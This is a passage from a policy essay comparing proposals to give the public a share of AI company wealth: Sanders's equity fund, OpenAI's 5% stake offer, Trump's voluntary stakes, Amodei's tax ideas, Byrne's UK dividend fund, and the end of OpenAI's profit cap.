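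Sanders's office argues that if the companies lose value, they would bear the loss, not the government. That is true of the Treasury, which would pay nothing for the shares, but anyone who had come to depend on the payment would lose income. This might do less harm if share prices fell because AI had disappointed, since more people would still have jobs. It would be worse if AI did most of the work and competition among AI companies wiped out their profits, although people would then pay less for what AI produced.

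### Public control and its critics

Sanders wants control over the companies as much as money from them. He argues that they built their models from everyone's books, code and conversations, and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". The fund would hold half of every class of shares, including any that give founders extra votes, so it could block most shareholder resolutions but not pass one on its own. It would also elect as many directors as its votes allowed.

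The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even at the company's expense, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The goals don't include a large payment to the public, so people might come to depend on commissioners who had no duty to protect their income. One argument for leaving that goal out is that commissioners whose job was to maximise the dividend would have a reason to resist safety rules.

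*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, finds the plan contradictory because Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion while also proposing a moratorium on new data centres. The proposals are consistent if his main aim is control, but then voters shouldn't count on the $1,000.

One of the American Action Forum's objections is cronyism. Companies could use the government's seat on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and suppliers might care more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products. This is a reasonable fear, although the commission would at least stand between the president and the companies.

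Another objection is that a single owner with large stakes in rival companies has less reason to want them to compete hard. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate rivals' behaviour, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every government director has the same goals. Large index-fund managers already own several per cent of most of these companies, and economists disagree about how much harm that does. A half share in each would be a much stronger form of common ownership. Weaker competition would raise the fund's dividends, but partly because the companies would charge higher prices to the people who receive them.

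The forum also objects that directors would no longer have to put shareholders first. Sanders intends this, but he doesn't seem to have considered how it would affect share prices. Investors would pay less for shares in a company whose directors could ignore their interests, and the fund's half would lose value in the same proportion. The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before any such law existed.

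Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a more basic objection in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. He argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas this fund would take private property. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource because people everywhere created what the models learned from. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders could challenge the law in court as unconstitutional.

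Roll Call reported that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders can introduce it again in a Congress that Democrats control, but Trump could still veto it.

### OpenAI's fund and its offer of 5%

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund two months before Sanders published his bill. Its April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggested that AI firms help seed a fund that would invest in varied long-term assets and pay the returns directly to citizens. The company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). It also offered research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for its own products, for work that builds on these ideas. A company that pays for research on how to share its wealth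 may shape the answers, even if it never asks for a particular result. A critic in Tech Policy Press read the paper as marketing in the form of policy (*OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*).

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI would donate its shares rather than sell them. Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated they would take part.

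At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each American, and if the fund paid out 5% a year, everyone would get about $6. A wider scheme would pay more, but still not enough to live on. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby), Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that 5% of the twelve largest American AI companies, divided among people under 18, would give each a one-time sum of a little under $20,000. At a 5% withdrawal rate, that would be just under $1,000 a year.

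The timing made people suspicious. Six days before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win favour (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). Mallaby thinks Altman wanted to signal to investors that the government would help OpenAI win contracts. Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), suggests that AI companies want insurance against regulation and foreign competition.

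Altman's explanation is that the public should share in the gains from AI. He had raised the idea of a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before the delay, so the dispute over GPT-5.6 can't be its source. The dispute might still explain why the talks became more serious, or why somebody told the press about them. Press reports can't settle this, because a company that sincerely wanted to share its wealth and one that wanted protection could make the same offer. The terms would be better evidence, but there were no final terms. If OpenAI were willing to give the shares to a fund that no administration could influence, and asked for nothing in return, the political explanation would be much weaker.

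### A government that regulates what it owns

If the government owned part of OpenAI, officials deciding whether to hold back a new model would also affect the value of the public's shares. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. The loss on a 5% stake would be tiny for a government that spends some $7 trillion a year, so the financial temptation to allow the release would be weak. The political temptation could be stronger if the shares were held in millions of personal accounts and voters could see their value fall.

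If the government held a stake in only some of the companies, it would gain when they beat their rivals, and so would have a reason to favour them. Altman's plan for every lab to give a 5% stake would remove the reason to favour one lab over another, but the government would still have a reason to favour all of them over newcomers and free models that anyone can download.

The Trump administration already owns stakes in many companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts thirty deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, in fields such as chips, minerals and quantum computing. The government keeps no central public record of them. In Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), a Treasury spokesperson said that agencies report their holdings "in different ways". A wealth fund with records like these would lose a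 lot of points on Truman's scoreboard for such funds.

Owning part of a company can affect how officials behave, as the largest deal shows. In August 2025 the government turned grants for the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake. Lutnick then called the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a New York Times report that Mallaby describes. By July 2026, Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, far more than chip stocks in general. Some of the gain may come from the government's help in finding customers, though Intel's business may also have improved for other reasons. Taxpayers have gained only on paper, and Mallaby doubts the government will sell, since selling would hurt the company it is trying to help.

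During the 2008 financial crisis, the government also took large stakes in companies, including about 60% of General Motors. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, points out that Congress approved those rescues and that the government sold its shares within about five years. No single law authorizes the recent deals, and they have no planned end. One lawsuit challenges the Intel stake on the grounds that the government needed permission from Congress.

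Trump endorsed public stakes in AI companies on 5 June 2026, days after Sanders first described his plan. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump said sharing ownership with the public "would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* reported one motive he gave, which was that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're gonna like it better". Unlike Sanders, he meant voluntary stakes. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part.

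Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred shares to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House had published no details by July. In October, Cameron's policy blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the fund as an idea in circulation. A deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

### Taxes, accounts and grid connections

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more emphasis on taxes. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, much of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. Governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, or they could give everyone a capital account.

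Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for this. It probably would, but legislators would still have to be willing to tax it, and the owners would have more to spend on stopping them as the economy grew. Anthropic has also suggested accounts that give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. These would direct money to people who need it, but officials would have to decide which jobs count. They could also miss young people whom companies never hired, who seem to account for most of the missing white-collar jobs so far.

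Liam Byrne, a British Labour MP, starts from what the state can offer AI companies. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure or data helped to create them. Data centres can wait a very long time for a grid connection, and Byrne mentions that Microsoft had been offered dates as late as 2033. A state that could connect a company sooner would have something valuable to trade for shares.

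This is real leverage that doesn't depend on anyone's work, but most of it is gone once the data centre is connected. Ministers who had traded connections for shares would also want the project to succeed, which might make them less willing to listen to its neighbours. If Wossnig is right that the lasting profit goes to the owner of the model, a share in a British data centre could bring in little of it, because the model's owner may be American.

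Byrne wants to build on the UK Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British start-ups. The fund has £500 million (Global Government Forum, *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*, 2026), or about £7 per person in the UK.

| Proposal | The public's share | Likely payment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half of every large AI company | About $1,000 a year, if dividends covered it | In the Senate, lapses in January 2027 |
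| OpenAI | 5% of the company, and of any others that join | About $6 a year from OpenAI alone | Early talks in July, no final terms |
| Trump | Voluntary stakes of unknown size | Unknown | No details released by July |
| Amodei | None fixed, since taxes would pay | Unknown | Ideas in an essay |
| Byrne | A share in return for public help | Unknown | An MP's proposal |

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

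OpenAI had made an earlier promise about sharing its wealth. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

The cap ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and got about 26% of the shares.

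This change matters most if AI becomes extremely profitable. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion and the company eventually paid out $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rule, but a 26% share gives it $2.6 trillion. If the company paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule and would get $260 billion under the new one. The new rule therefore leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if OpenAI makes the extreme profits the cap was designed for.

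OpenAI gave up its profit cap before it had earned any of the profits the cap was meant to limit. It needed huge sums from investors, who preferred ordinary shares, and the public had no way to hold it to the old terms. Nonprofit control survived partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could defend it through their legal power over the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's chair said the company had made several changes after talking to them. California's attorney general listed his gains as protection for charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment to stay in the state, but didn't mention the cap.

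*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed a firmer version of such a promise. An AI company would sign a legally binding commitment to give away a set share of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. Signing early should be cheap. If a company thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of owing $500 billion, the promise costs it about $500 million on average, and it gains goodwill immediately. The contract is meant to solve the commitment problem, because a court could enforce it even if the company no longer wanted to pay.

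The OpenAI case suggests that such a contract would need to stop the people who signed it from rewriting it among themselves, and to give somebody with a reason to sue the right to do so. No leading AI company has announced that it has signed one. One case can't show that voluntary promises always fail, and OpenAI can argue that its foundation now holds something more valuable than a claim on distant profits. But the company changed the terms just as it was becoming valuable, which is when the commitment problem would be expected to put a promise under strain.

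### Election money and public opinion

Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections made it harder to negotiate with their executives. The threat of such spending can work even if the companies spend nothing, since a legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may decide not to sponsor a bill.

In 2025, people in the AI industry started Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both sides had industry money and fought mainly over regulation. Nobody spent comparable sums on behalf of people who might lose their jobs.

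The money doesn't seem to have bought much in the November 2026 midterms, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the AI news site Transformer, judged that industry groups had done poorly and groups in favour of AI safety had done well. It also found that AI had decided few races apart from some local ones and ballot measures. When one party wins by wide margins, a group's record depends a lot on which party's candidates it backed, so this is weak evidence that voters rejected the industry. The industry groups' poor record does fit Ansolabehere and colleagues' conclusion that political donations mostly don't buy policy.

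Polls show that people expect to lose out, but that doesn't mean they want a public fund. In a May 2026 survey by King's College London that Byrne cites, 65% of the British public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. In the United States, the think tank Third Way found that opposition to data centres had more to do with distrust of large corporations and government than with feelings about AI. Someone who distrusts both might like the idea of a dividend but not want the government to run the fund that pays it.

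This distrust has already given people some leverage. In August 2026 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on data centre approvals, and politicians in both parties have called for similar halts. A company that needs permission to build has a reason to offer local people something in return, but this doesn't help people elsewhere who lose their jobs to the AI run in the same data centre.
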